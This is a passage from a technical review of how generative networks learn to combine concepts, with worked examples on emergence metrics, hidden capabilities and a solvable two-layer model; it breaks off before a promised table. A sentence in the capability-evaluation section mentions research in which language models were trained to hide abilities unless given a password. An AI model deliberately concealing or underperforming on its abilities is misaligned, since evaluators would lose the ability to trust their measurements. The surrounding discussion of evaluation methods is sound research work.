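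Colour was the bottleneck for all the unseen blue classes, while shape was the bottleneck for small red triangles. Okawa and colleagues point out that red was the majority colour in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the four training classes were equally common, circles and large objects each made up three quarters of the data, just as red objects did. Another possible cause is the concept signal, since changing an object's colour may alter the picture less than changing its shape or size.

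Okawa and colleagues found the same order when they removed the network's attention layers and when they added a fourth concept, a white or black background. With four concepts, accuracy rose first at distance 1, then at distance 2 and then at distance 3.

The results on real photographs were messier. Okawa and colleagues trained on 15,000 pictures from CelebA, shrunk to 48 × 48 pixels, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts. Accuracy again began to rise at distance 1 before distance 2, but one class at distance 1 improved even before the training classes did. They attribute this exception to the data containing more women than men, and the network did learn to generate women sooner. That explanation is plausible, but they would need to retrain on equal numbers of men and women to confirm it.

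They also blame limited training time for the classes that stayed below 100%. But because the classifiers themselves make errors, even a perfect generator would score at most about 78%, so longer training could not have raised these classes to 100%.

### One run scored in two ways

Okawa and colleagues scored the small blue triangles from a single run in two ways. The product score counts an image only if its shape, colour and size are all correct. The additive score adds up the progress on each property. The product score stayed low for much of training and then rose suddenly, while the additive score followed a fairly smooth curve, which they call deceptive.

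For example, suppose a network always gets the shape and size right but never the colour. Its additive score, the average of the three accuracies, is 67%, and its product score is zero. If the network then learns the colour too, the additive score rises by 33 points and the product score by 100.

Multiplication explains why early progress on shape and size is invisible in the product score, but not why the final rise is steep. Once shape and size are almost always right, the product score nearly equals colour accuracy, so its steep rise comes from a fast, late improvement in colour that needs a separate explanation.

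The small test sample (50 images per class) can also make a rise look more sudden than it is. If a network draws 1% of its small blue triangles correctly, a sample of 50 will contain no correct ones about 60% of the time. Testing on 1,000 images would show much more of the early progress.

### A toy model of the delay

Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that composition partly explains the sharp gains seen in large networks, because a network must be able to do every part of a composed task before it can do the whole. They illustrate this with a toy model.

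Suppose a task needs n atomic abilities, and that at each training step the network has a probability p of learning any ability it still lacks. The probability that it still lacks a particular ability after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the probability that it has learned the ability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. If the abilities are independent and the network never forgets one, the probability that it has all n is

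P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

Solving for t gives the time at which this probability reaches a chosen level P*:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)

This is rounded up to a whole step. With p = 0.05, the unrounded times are:

| Abilities needed | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Climb from 10% to 90% | Ratio of 90% time to 10% time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 44.9 | about 43 steps | 22 |
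| 3 | 12.2 | 30.8 | 65.6 | about 53 steps | 5.4 |
| 10 | 30.8 | 52.7 | 88.9 | about 58 steps | 2.9 |

The halfway point therefore falls at step 14 for one ability, step 31 for three and step 53 for ten. The delay grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities, n, so tasks that combine many abilities become possible soon after tasks that combine few. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a network that keeps acquiring atomic abilities will show an "explosion of capabilities".

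The table shows that when more parts are combined, P stays flat at first and then takes longer to climb, although they also say that learning becomes much sharper. The steepest rise is also smaller. P rises by 5 percentage points in the first step for one ability, but never by more than about 2 points per step for ten.

The rise is sharper only relative to the time already elapsed. Going from 10% to 90% means training 22 times as long for one ability, but less than three times as long for ten. Researchers often plot model size or training data on a logarithmic axis, where equal ratios take up equal space, so the curve for ten abilities looks much steeper than the curve for one.

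This curve is also hard to compare with a real one because P is the probability that a network has the composed ability, not the accuracy of a particular network. In any single run of the toy model, the composed ability appears all at once, as soon as the network has the last part. The curve is smooth because it averages over many runs. Okawa and colleagues find the toy curves "strikingly similar" to their network's accuracy, but the resemblance is weak evidence because the two curves measure different things.

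### Where the assumptions break down

The logarithmic delay depends on the abilities being independent. If the network could start learning each ability only after finishing the previous one, it would need n/p steps on average, or 200 for ten abilities, compared with about 58 if it learned them independently. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites earlier work in which composition produces "domino" effects in the order of learning, which would mean the abilities are not independent.

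Okawa and colleagues' own curves conflict more directly with the toy model. In that model, a network that has learned to make objects blue can do so for every class. The real network did so around epoch 20 for the unseen classes at distance 1, but needed until about epoch 40 for small blue triangles. This delay appears even when colour accuracy is measured by itself, so it can't come from multiplying colour by shape and size. At epoch 20, the network seems to have learned how to use blue in certain contexts rather than the general ability the model assumes.

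*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models. Researchers installed skills separately in several models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and then combined them. In nearly every case, accuracy was significantly below the level expected if the skills were independent. Median accuracy was 100% when a new skill was combined with operations that had accompanied it in training. So two skills that each work alone may still need some training together.

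The assumption that networks don't forget is safer when the mix of training data stays fixed, since the network keeps training on what it has already learned. It fails when the data change, as in Okawa and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, where new classes overwrote old ones.

The toy model also assumes that having all the parts is enough. But the network that Ramesh and colleagues trained on single functions did poorly on long chains, although it had practised every function. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study mathematically, and derives conditions under which a composition fails even though the network has learned its premises. In this theory, a single linking fact can suddenly make many new inferences possible. A composed ability can therefore also appear suddenly when the missing piece is a connection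 between things the network has already learned.

### The case that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that researchers create most apparent jumps by choosing harsh metrics. Suppose the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be correct, accuracy is roughly pᴸ. For five tokens, this gives:

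| Probability of each token being right | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the per-token error, while accuracy stays near its minimum and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but say that treating them as independent still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

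They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump with model size. On the same outputs, token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance.

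They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that another researcher had labelled as emergent appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest. Finally, they produced new "emergent abilities" on purpose. An image classifier that improved smoothly on single handwritten digits appeared to improve suddenly when they gave credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly.

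This is strong evidence that a jump in accuracy alone proves little. But it doesn't show that every jump is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Replies to the metric argument

Lubana and colleagues object that a metric has to respect the structure of the task. Take 10 + 11, where the right answer is 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance treats them as equally good, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. (Lubana and colleagues describe the metric as the average distance between digits and say that both answers score 1. Their formula actually gives 0.5 for both, but the tie remains.)

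The example shows that partial credit can be a poor measure of progress in arithmetic, but not that a better measure would jump. Numerical error also gives partial credit, and it might fall smoothly. It also isn't obvious that 22 reflects more progress than 11, since a network learning column addition from the right would get the last digit right first, as in 11.

Better evidence comes from continuous measures that change abruptly. In Lubana and colleagues' artificial language, the network learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs at about step 1,000, and both this ability and the training loss changed suddenly at that point. The loss is continuous, so a strict pass/fail threshold can't have caused its drop. Lubana and colleagues explain a later change with percolation theory. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous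 jumps in several continuous measures.

A smooth average loss can also hide sudden changes. Lubana and colleagues found that their total loss dropped less sharply than the losses for some individual tasks, probably because of averaging.

The evidence from larger language models is more mixed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their performance on 12 tests with their training loss. On four tests, including school and professional exam questions and maths problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which began to rise at a similar loss.

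This is evidence for a threshold that doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. However, performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Either would be hard to predict from earlier results.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps in performance. The formula divides the total change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the score rises 70 points at the last step. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, on which performance jumps under more than one metric.

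### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Both sides of this dispute usually rely on one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seed. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Average accuracy rose fairly gradually with size because a growing share of runs succeeded, but the most common result jumped. The curves for some individual seeds also jumped, while others were smooth. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

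The toy model predicts a similar split during training, since at any step some networks have every part and the rest lack the composed ability entirely. An experimenter could test this by training many image generators with different seeds and plotting their accuracy on the unseen class at a fixed step. Two clusters would support all-or-nothing learning, while a single cluster that moves steadily upward over training would suggest gradual improvement within each network. The test is practical with Park and colleagues' two-concept experiment, since 100 runs would take less than a day and a half on one processor.

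### What the multiplicative account concedes

Anyone who accepts the multiplicative account must also accept much of what Schaeffer and colleagues argue. Their formula and the toy model both multiply quantities that improve gradually, and Okawa and colleagues cite the Schaeffer paper as making a similar claim. In both cases, performance on the whole task can rise sharply without any sudden change inside the network, and anyone who measures the parts should be able to predict the rise.

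The disagreement is over whether the multiplication is part of the task or only part of the scoring. Okawa and colleagues have the better case when the request is for a small blue triangle. A small red triangle is wrong however well the network has learned shapes and sizes, so the product score measures what the user cares about. The additive score is still useful for forecasting because it shows progress that the product score doesn't show.

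However, measuring the component abilities in easy settings can give a misleading forecast. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, a forecaster who relied on colour accuracy at distance 1 would have expected small blue triangles about 20 epochs too early. The forecaster would have to measure colour accuracy on the small triangles themselves.

### When longer chains come first

In the toy model, a task with fewer parts is always more likely to be learned by any given step. Ramesh and colleagues checked this by tracking accuracy during training on chains with different numbers of active functions. All the networks used the step-by-step format, and the order depended on the training data:

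- With the single-function chains plus a few longer in-order ones, the network mastered short chains first, as the toy model predicts.
- With 25 random in-order chains, it was better at longer chains before shorter ones.
- With 50 random chains, neither pattern was clear.

The 25-chain result shows that networks do not always learn simple compositions before complex ones. This may be partly because short chains are rare in a random sample.

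Concept distance doesn't explain why short chains were harder. A random training chain is as likely to have the identity in a given position as any other option, so on average it matches a short chain in as many positions as a long one. But few training chains contain several identities, so the network gets little practice at copying the same string repeatedly. This may explain the difficulty, although Ramesh and colleagues did not test it. Replacing the identity with a fifth ordinary function at each position would remove the copying, and if this explanation is right, the difference should disappear.

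*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a stable order across families of large language models, but Ramesh and colleagues' result suggests that such an order could change with the training data.

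## Testing for abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A network can have a composed ability before it responds correctly to an ordinary prompt. Researchers usually date the ability from the first checkpoint at which such a prompt works, which can be too late. Park and colleagues got their image generators to draw small blue circles about 2,000 gradient steps before the ordinary prompt worked, and did the same with networks that kept failing on the ordinary prompt. They use the term "hidden capability" for an ability that an intervention on the network or its input can draw out but an ordinary prompt cannot.

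### Training as a path through concept space

Concept space has one axis for each concept. In the two-concept experiment, the horizontal axis is colour, from red at 0 to blue at 1, and the vertical axis is size, from large at 0 to small at 1. To place a checkpoint in this space, Park and colleagues generate images for one label and average the probabilities that their probes give to "blue" and "small". If the label specifies a small blue circle, a perfect network is at (1, 1), and a network that draws small red circles instead is at (0, 1). The points from successive checkpoints form a path that shows what the network draws when it is wrong, which an accuracy curve does not show.

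Park and colleagues first tested whether concept signal controls the speed of learning. They varied the contrast between red and blue in some datasets and the difference between large and small in others. More contrast made the networks learn colour faster, and a bigger size difference made them learn size faster. This makes sense because the loss depends on pixel differences. When the gap in the red and blue levels shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, the squared error from drawing the wrong colour falls by a factor of 16, so the network gains much less from getting it right. When background colour was added as a third concept, changing one signal also shifted the learning speed of the other concepts, though by less.

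Concept signal also determined which mistake the networks made first. The prompt for a small blue circle initially produced small red circles if size had the stronger signal, and large blue circles if colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, meaning that the output for an unseen label resembles the training class that matches it on the concept with the strongest signal. Both wrong classes are at concept distance 1 from the right one, so one could not have predicted the mistake from distance alone.

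Later in training, the path turns sharply away from the memorized class and heads for (1, 1). When the signals are very unequal, it first goes almost all the way to the wrong class, so it takes longer to reach (1, 1). Someone who stops training too early could end up with a generator that produces familiar pictures in response to new requests, and might not notice because the turn is hard to see in the loss or the accuracy.

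Park and colleagues can imitate these paths with a simple formula. They assume that the network moves toward a target that itself shifts over time:

d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)))

z̃ is the memorized class, ẑ is the class in the prompt, and t₀ is the time of the switch. The simulated paths look much like the real ones, but the formula assumes the switch and so can't explain it. In a later solvable model, similar paths follow from the training process itself.

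### Three ways to ask for the same picture

To find out what happens at the turn, Park and colleagues took checkpoints from five runs with a fairly weak colour signal. They asked each checkpoint for a small blue circle in three ways:

- The plain prompt gives the blue used in training, with red, green and blue levels of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
- The exaggerated prompt asks for a purer blue than any in training. They tried levels up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
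- The linear intervention leaves the prompt alone and changes the vector h that represents it inside the network.

The formula for the intervention is

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

To find h_blue, they convert a very pure blue into the network's internal representation and take the part of h that points in the same direction. They find h_large in a similar way. The intervention strengthens the "blue" part of the request and weakens any "large" part. They test four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1.

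With the plain prompt, some runs reached about 100% accuracy after roughly 8,000 steps and others failed. With either of the other two methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps, close to the turn in the path. The random seed strongly affected whether the plain prompt worked but had very little effect on when the other two methods began to work.

Park and colleagues conclude that learning has two phases. In the first, which ends at the turn, the network becomes able to change colour and size independently. In the second, it learns to connect the ordinary label to this ability. They hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and at a consistent time, but that plain prompts can take arbitrarily long to start eliciting them.

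The comparison favours the exaggerated prompt, because the researchers tried five strengths of it at each checkpoint and reported the best score. Suppose they scored 32 images per prompt and each of the five prompts had a true success rate of 50%. Luck would then raise the best of the five scores by about 10 percentage points on average. That is too little to explain runs in which the plain prompt fails and the exaggerated one succeeds almost every time.

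They also tried classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its label more closely. At each step, the program predicts the noise with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference. Guidance helped only after the turn, and the turn remained sharp at every guidance strength they tried.

### Moving the final embedding module into earlier checkpoints

If the second phase only connects labels to an existing ability, it should mainly change the embedding module, the part of the network that turns a label into h. Park and colleagues tested this by putting the embedding module from the last checkpoint into earlier checkpoints and then using the plain prompt.

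In some runs, the patched networks began to draw small blue circles at about the step when the other interventions started to work. Evidently, the rest of the network could already draw them by then and lacked only a suitable translation of the label. In other runs, patching did not work that early.

The main text of the paper limits the claim to runs in which the final network responds to the plain prompt. This is reasonable because a final module that never learned the translation cannot supply it to an earlier network. The appendix makes a weaker claim, that the two parts "might" have separate roles in some runs. A failed patch is hard to interpret because the final module developed alongside the rest of the network and may not work with an earlier version of it. The opposite swap, putting an early embedding module into a successful final network, would be a useful check. If the network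 then fails, the translation is what the second phase adds.

An earlier workshop paper, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models* (Park et al., 2024), proposes measuring how well the embedding separates the concepts. This could track the second phase without patching the network.

### Women in hats

The two kinds of test differed most on photographs. Park and colleagues trained a network on CelebA pictures of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. The plain prompt failed throughout 2 million training steps, with the network drawing women without hats instead. With the linear intervention, accuracy began to rise at about 500,000 steps. An evaluator using only plain prompts could have trained the network for four times that long and still concluded that it couldn't combine the two concepts.

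A second experiment with photographs, on gender and smiling, gave a less clear result. The path again started toward a familiar class, women who were not smiling, and then turned. The main text says that the network learned to generalize, but the appendix says that it had not fully done so after 2 million steps, and that as it improved on one concept it got worse on the other. The appendix is more detailed and probably more accurate.

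In the three-concept version, when size had the strongest signal, the plain prompt failed on two unseen classes throughout 80,000 steps. Park and colleagues infer from sharp turns in the paths that the network could already change the background colour. The evidence is weaker than in the hat case because it relies only on the shape of the paths.

### Labels that leave something out

Park and colleagues suspect that incomplete training captions, such as "strawberry" for a red strawberry, also hide a model's abilities. When they asked PixArt-α, a public image generator, for a yellow strawberry, it produced a red one.

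In their small-scale version of this problem, they masked "red" in some of the labels for red triangles, then used a complete label to ask the networks for blue triangles, the class not seen in training. As they masked more labels, the networks took longer to learn, and the colour of the triangles shifted from blue through purple to red. With every label masked, the networks drew only red triangles.

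The paper describes the shift with another simple formula, in which the colour the network moves towards during training changes from blue to red in proportion to the share of masked labels. At 50% masking, the formula predicts purple triangles in every run. In the experiment, the plain prompt failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, so the formula fits the average trend better than the individual runs. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt gave 100% accuracy in all five runs after about 1,000 steps.

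In an independent study, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) also found that incomplete labels can break compositional generalization. They trained diffusion models on a shape dataset modelled on that of Okawa and colleagues. Dropping each concept from the label with a probability of only 10% was usually enough to cause this failure, even though the test prompts were complete. Replacing exact values, such as a particular shade, with two-valued labels did less harm, and making both changes did the most. The researchers did not try interventions, so it's unclear whether their networks lacked the composed ability or only failed to connect it to the label.

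### Does the intervention reveal the ability or supply it?

Park and colleagues define a capability without limiting how the experimenter may elicit it. Taken literally, this would mean that a network has almost any drawing ability, since someone free to change anything inside it could make it draw almost any picture. An intervention is evidence that the network already had an ability only if the intervention is too simple to contain that ability itself.

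Their interventions do well by this standard. Neither uses a picture of a small blue circle. The vectors h_blue and h_large come from the network's own representation of the label, and the experimenter chooses only α and β. A choice among 16 settings carries at most four bits, which is far too little to describe how to draw anything.

The interventions fail on checkpoints from before the turn. These failures are a useful control because they show that a strong push toward blue is not enough by itself, and that something in the network must change first.

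It is less certain that the change is in the ability to compose. When the colour signal is weak, networks learn size before colour even for the training classes, so an intervention at an early checkpoint might fail because the network can't yet draw blue circles of any size. The right comparison is with large blue circles at the same checkpoint. If the network draws those correctly and the interventions still fail on small ones, it can't yet combine blue with small size.

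The 2,000-step gap could also arise from a gradual change. Suppose the network's response to colour in small circles grows smoothly from the turn onward, so that it makes only a fraction g of the specified change from red. Let colour be the blue level minus the red level, so that the training red is −0.2 and the training blue is 0.2, and suppose the probe's output switches at 0. The plain prompt specifies a change of 0.4, so it succeeds once g passes 0.5. The most exaggerated prompt specifies a change of 1.1, so it succeeds once g passes 0.18. The exaggerated prompt would therefore work earlier even if the network had only a weak response to colour and no complete, hidden ability.

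Plotting the five strengths of the exaggerated prompt separately would help decide between these accounts. If the ability appears all at once, most strengths should begin to work at about the same step. If the response grows gradually, they should begin to work in order, from strongest to weakest. Reporting only the best score hides this difference. The linear intervention starts to work at about the same time, which is some evidence for a sudden change, but that result also comes from trying a range of strengths.

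Other methods add more to the network, which makes it harder to tell whether they reveal an ability or supply it. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), a program extracts reusable concepts from a trained diffusion model, combines them mathematically and uses the result to guide image generation. The paper concludes that the model already encodes unseen combinations. The concepts come from the model, but the program combines them, so this is weaker evidence that the model can combine them itself. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that patching learned attention patterns into an earlier language-model checkpoint can bring out an ability, but those patterns may be what the checkpoint was missing.

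### Later tests of what prompts miss

The closest follow-up is *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, by Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025). Their images show one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There are 54 combinations, with 1,000 images of each in the balanced dataset. To get the network to produce a combination, they freeze its weights and fit a steering vector, which they add either to the encoded prompt or to the narrowest layer of the U-Net. They choose the vector that best helps the network remove noise from example images of that combination.

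On balanced data, plain prompts and steering of the encoded prompt both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The differences appeared when Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made the data worse:

| Problem in the training data | Plain prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A concept appears in less than about 1% of images | accuracy drops sharply | accuracy drops less |
| No square ever appears in front | fails | over 50% when steering the encoded prompt |
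| The rear shape is blue if and only if it is a circle | fails to separate the two | moderately successful |
| Captions never mention one of the concepts | near chance on that concept | slightly better, but still poor |

They also used CelebA pictures of men and women with and without hats. One training set had the same three classes as Park and colleagues' hat experiment, and steering again produced women in hats more reliably than prompts did.

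This supports the general claim that testing a diffusion model with prompts can underestimate its abilities. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because the steering vector comes from images of the target. In the hat experiment, the researchers fitted the vector to 100 pictures of the combination they were testing, so some of the success may come from information in those pictures.

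The last row of the table is a good control for this, because steering had example images there too but still couldn't reliably produce a concept that the captions had never named. On CelebA, accuracy was about 50% when the captions left out one two-valued concept and about 25% when they left out both, which is what guessing would give. So fitting a vector to target images does not supply every missing distinction. The result is compatible with Park and colleagues' success at 50% masking, since half of their labels for red triangles still named the colour.

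Steering had mixed results on Stable Diffusion v1.5. It helped the model draw laboratory beakers, but was unreliable for people walking left and sometimes turned them to the right. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because captions seldom mention the direction. They tested finished networks in all these experiments, so their results don't show whether hidden capabilities appear suddenly during training.

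Results from plain prompts can depend heavily on the random seed, as a more recent study shows. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained ten networks to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315° and tested them on the remaining angles. Four networks drew all of those angles accurately, three had average errors of 8° to 15°, and three failed badly near 0°. The task tests extrapolation along one concept rather than composition, but the split between runs resembles the one in Park and colleagues' experiment. Applying interventions to the six weaker networks would help test whether hidden capabilities are as common as Park and colleagues suggest.

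Sethi and colleagues also found that, in a network trained on size, position, shape and colour, asking for a position outside the training range lowered accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, although the requested shapes were ordinary. An extreme value for one concept can therefore reduce accuracy on another, so a network may still have an ability when an exaggerated prompt fails to reveal it.

Park and colleagues' hypothesis covers generative models in general, but their evidence comes from diffusion models, which predict continuous values. Farid and colleagues found that MaskGIT, which builds images from a fixed set of discrete tokens, was much worse at unseen combinations than a diffusion model with the same tokenizer. Nobody in these studies tested whether MaskGIT has the same abilities but does not reveal them under ordinary prompts.

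### How this differs from grokking

Grokking also involves a long delay followed by sudden success. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in an image generator in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The network received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum, starting again from 0 after 22. It soon got the training pairs right but stayed near chance for a long time on pairs withheld from training, then became almost perfect on those too.

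Park and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and point to two differences. One is that their test combinations lie outside the training distribution, whereas grokking experiments usually test on more data of the same kind. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues withheld each pair of letters in both orders, so their network also had to combine familiar parts in a new way.

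The other difference is that earlier studies of grokking found gradual progress inside the network before test accuracy jumped, while Park and colleagues found a sudden change even when they intervened on internal representations. This is a disagreement about mechanism, but Park and colleagues measured accuracy under the best intervention, which can jump even when the underlying change is smooth. A continuous measure, such as the average colour of the circles under a fixed intervention, would be more convincing.

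Grokking is a gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data, whereas a hidden capability is a gap between its performance under two ways of eliciting the same output. A network could show both. Researchers could test whether Kim and colleagues' network did by intervening on it during its long period of near-chance performance.

### Competence, performance and capability evaluations

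Park and colleagues borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it on a particular occasion. A bilingual person who usually speaks one language is still competent in the other, but an observer may not discover this without giving the person a reason to speak it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. A model that can't answer a test in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Conversely, *Just aware enough* (2026) points out that a system can succeed without the underlying competence, for example by memorizing the answers.

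*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It isn't obvious what trying means for an image generator, but the interventions offer a practical substitute because they strengthen the request without telling the network how to fulfil it. The definition also requires reliable success. One good picture from hundreds of attempts would not meet that requirement, but success in all five runs from 6,000 steps onward comes close.

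A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that performance on dangerous tasks depends so heavily on the prompt that it is difficult to prove a system cannot do them. The hat experiment suggests that more training time and more attempts with the same plain prompt won't necessarily reveal a hidden ability.

Interventions can fail too, so evaluators need to know how often their methods find an ability that a model has. To check this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to hide some abilities unless the prompt contains a password.

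A report of a hidden capability should also specify the access needed to draw it out. Anyone who can type numbers into Park and colleagues' generator can exaggerate the colour, but only someone with the weights can change h. An ability that appears only when someone changes h is a smaller immediate risk than one a user can reach with an unusual prompt, as long as the company keeps its weights private. A company that publishes its weights has to assume that outsiders can use both methods.

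## Explaining the order of learning with a solvable model

Park and colleagues imitated their networks' paths through concept space using a formula with a gradual shift of target built in. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) devised a task simple enough to solve mathematically, in which gradient descent itself produces a similar turn in the path.

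### Copying a list of concept values

In the structured identity mapping task, a network has to output the same list of numbers it receives. This resembles generating an image and then measuring it with a perfect probe. The generator receives a label giving the colour and size of a circle and draws it, and the probe reads the colour and size back from the picture. If the picture is right, the output numbers match the input. Yang and colleagues leave out the picture and keep the mapping from numbers to numbers.

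Each of s concepts has its own axis. The training data consist of s clusters, and cluster p has its centre at distance μₚ from the origin along axis p, with zero on every other axis. The points scatter around each centre in a normal distribution, with standard deviation σᵢ along axis i. There can also be a cluster at the origin. The test point is the sum of all the centres:

x̂ = (μ₁, μ₂, …, μₛ, 0, …, 0)

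The zeros at the end are for extra axes that carry no concept.

With two concepts, this setup corresponds to the small blue circle experiment. Large red circles are centered at the origin, large blue circles at (μ₁, 0), small red circles at (0, μ₂) and the unseen small blue circles at (μ₁, μ₂). The distance μ represents the concept signal, and the spread σ represents variety within a concept, such as different shades of blue.

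This is a fair abstraction for studying when a network learns to combine concepts, but not whether it does. Yang and colleagues solve the task for linear networks with no constant term, whose output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs for each. If such a network copies (μ₁, 0) and (0, μ₂) correctly, it must also copy (μ₁, μ₂) correctly, so the theory cannot describe a network that fits its training data but never combines the concepts.

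### One layer

The simplest network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so f(x) = Wx. The entry wᵢⱼ determines how much input j contributes to output i. To copy its input exactly, the network needs 1 in every diagonal entry of W and 0 everywhere else.

With squared error, many training points and very small gradient steps, each entry approaches its correct value independently:

dwᵢⱼ/dt = −aⱼ (wᵢⱼ − correct value), where aⱼ = σⱼ² + μⱼ²/s

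The rate aⱼ is the average squared value of input j in the training data. If the weights start near zero, the output for concept k on the test point is

μₖ (1 − e^(−aₖt))

One of Yang and colleagues' settings has μ = (1, 2) and σ = 0.05 for both concepts. If the weaker concept is colour and the stronger is size, the rates are 0.0025 + 1/2 = 0.5025 for colour and 0.0025 + 4/2 = 2.0025 for size. Size is therefore about four times as fast:

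| Time | Progress on size | Progress on colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 87% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 87% |

The path bends towards small red circles before it reaches small blue ones. A probe that switches halfway between red and blue, and halfway between large and small, would return "small red circle" from time 0.35 to 1.38. This happens only because the network learns colour more slowly than size, although it looks like concept memorization.

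A wider spread also speeds up learning, but it can't easily change the order of learning when the signals differ greatly. For colour to be learned before size in this example, its spread would have to exceed about 1.2, more than the distance of 1 between red and blue. The cluster of small red circles would then cover the test point, so the test point would no longer be a new combination. Spread matters more when the signals are nearly equal.

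The one-layer network reproduces the order of learning, the bent path and the slowdown near the end of training. Experimenters could also check its prediction that, when the spread is small, doubling a concept's signal makes the network learn it four times as fast.

The solvable model doesn't reproduce a path that turns back, because each output moves steadily towards its target. It also predicts that blue appears at the same time in every context, since the colour output doesn't depend on size. But Okawa and colleagues' network learned to use blue later for small triangles than for the other unseen classes.

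Yang and colleagues report that a two-layer nonlinear network learned combinations of four concepts only after learning the simpler combinations they contain. However, they measured learning by total error, and in the one-layer network each extra concept adds its own error to the total. This makes the ordering almost automatic, so it doesn't explain the delay in colour alone.

### Two layers and a false start

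Yang and colleagues next analyse f(x) = UUᵀx, a two-layer network that uses the same weights U in both layers. The product W = UUᵀ still has to become 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, but its entries no longer change independently.

With two concepts and no extra axes, W has three distinct entries: one for size (w_s), one for colour (w_c) and a mixed entry (w_m) through which each concept affects the other. Their equations are

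dw_s/dt = 2a_s w_s(1 − w_s) − (a_s + a_c) w_m²

dw_c/dt = 2a_c w_c(1 − w_c) − (a_s + a_c) w_m²

dw_m/dt = w_m [(a_s + a_c) − ½(3a_s + a_c) w_s − ½(3a_c + a_s) w_c]

With the rates rounded to a_s = 2 and a_c = 0.5, training goes through these stages:

1. While all the entries are tiny, they grow exponentially, at rates of 4 for size, 2.5 for the mixed entry and 1 for colour. The mixed entry therefore outgrows the colour entry.
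2. If the mixed entry is positive, the size input adds to the colour output. The output for a small blue circle becomes bluer, although the network has barely learned colour.
3. Once the size entry passes about 0.77, the bracket in the last equation becomes negative and the mixed entry shrinks. The output loses its borrowed blue and turns back towards a small red circle.
4. The colour entry eventually grows large enough to make the output blue by itself.

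The mixed entry shrinks because it causes errors on the training data by making small red circles slightly blue. For the unseen small blue circle, the same shift toward blue happens to move the output closer to the correct color. Yang and colleagues call this an "illusion of generalizing" and the whole path "swing-by dynamics".

Solving the equations numerically, with the size and colour entries starting at 0.01 and the mixed entry at 0.008, gives these values:

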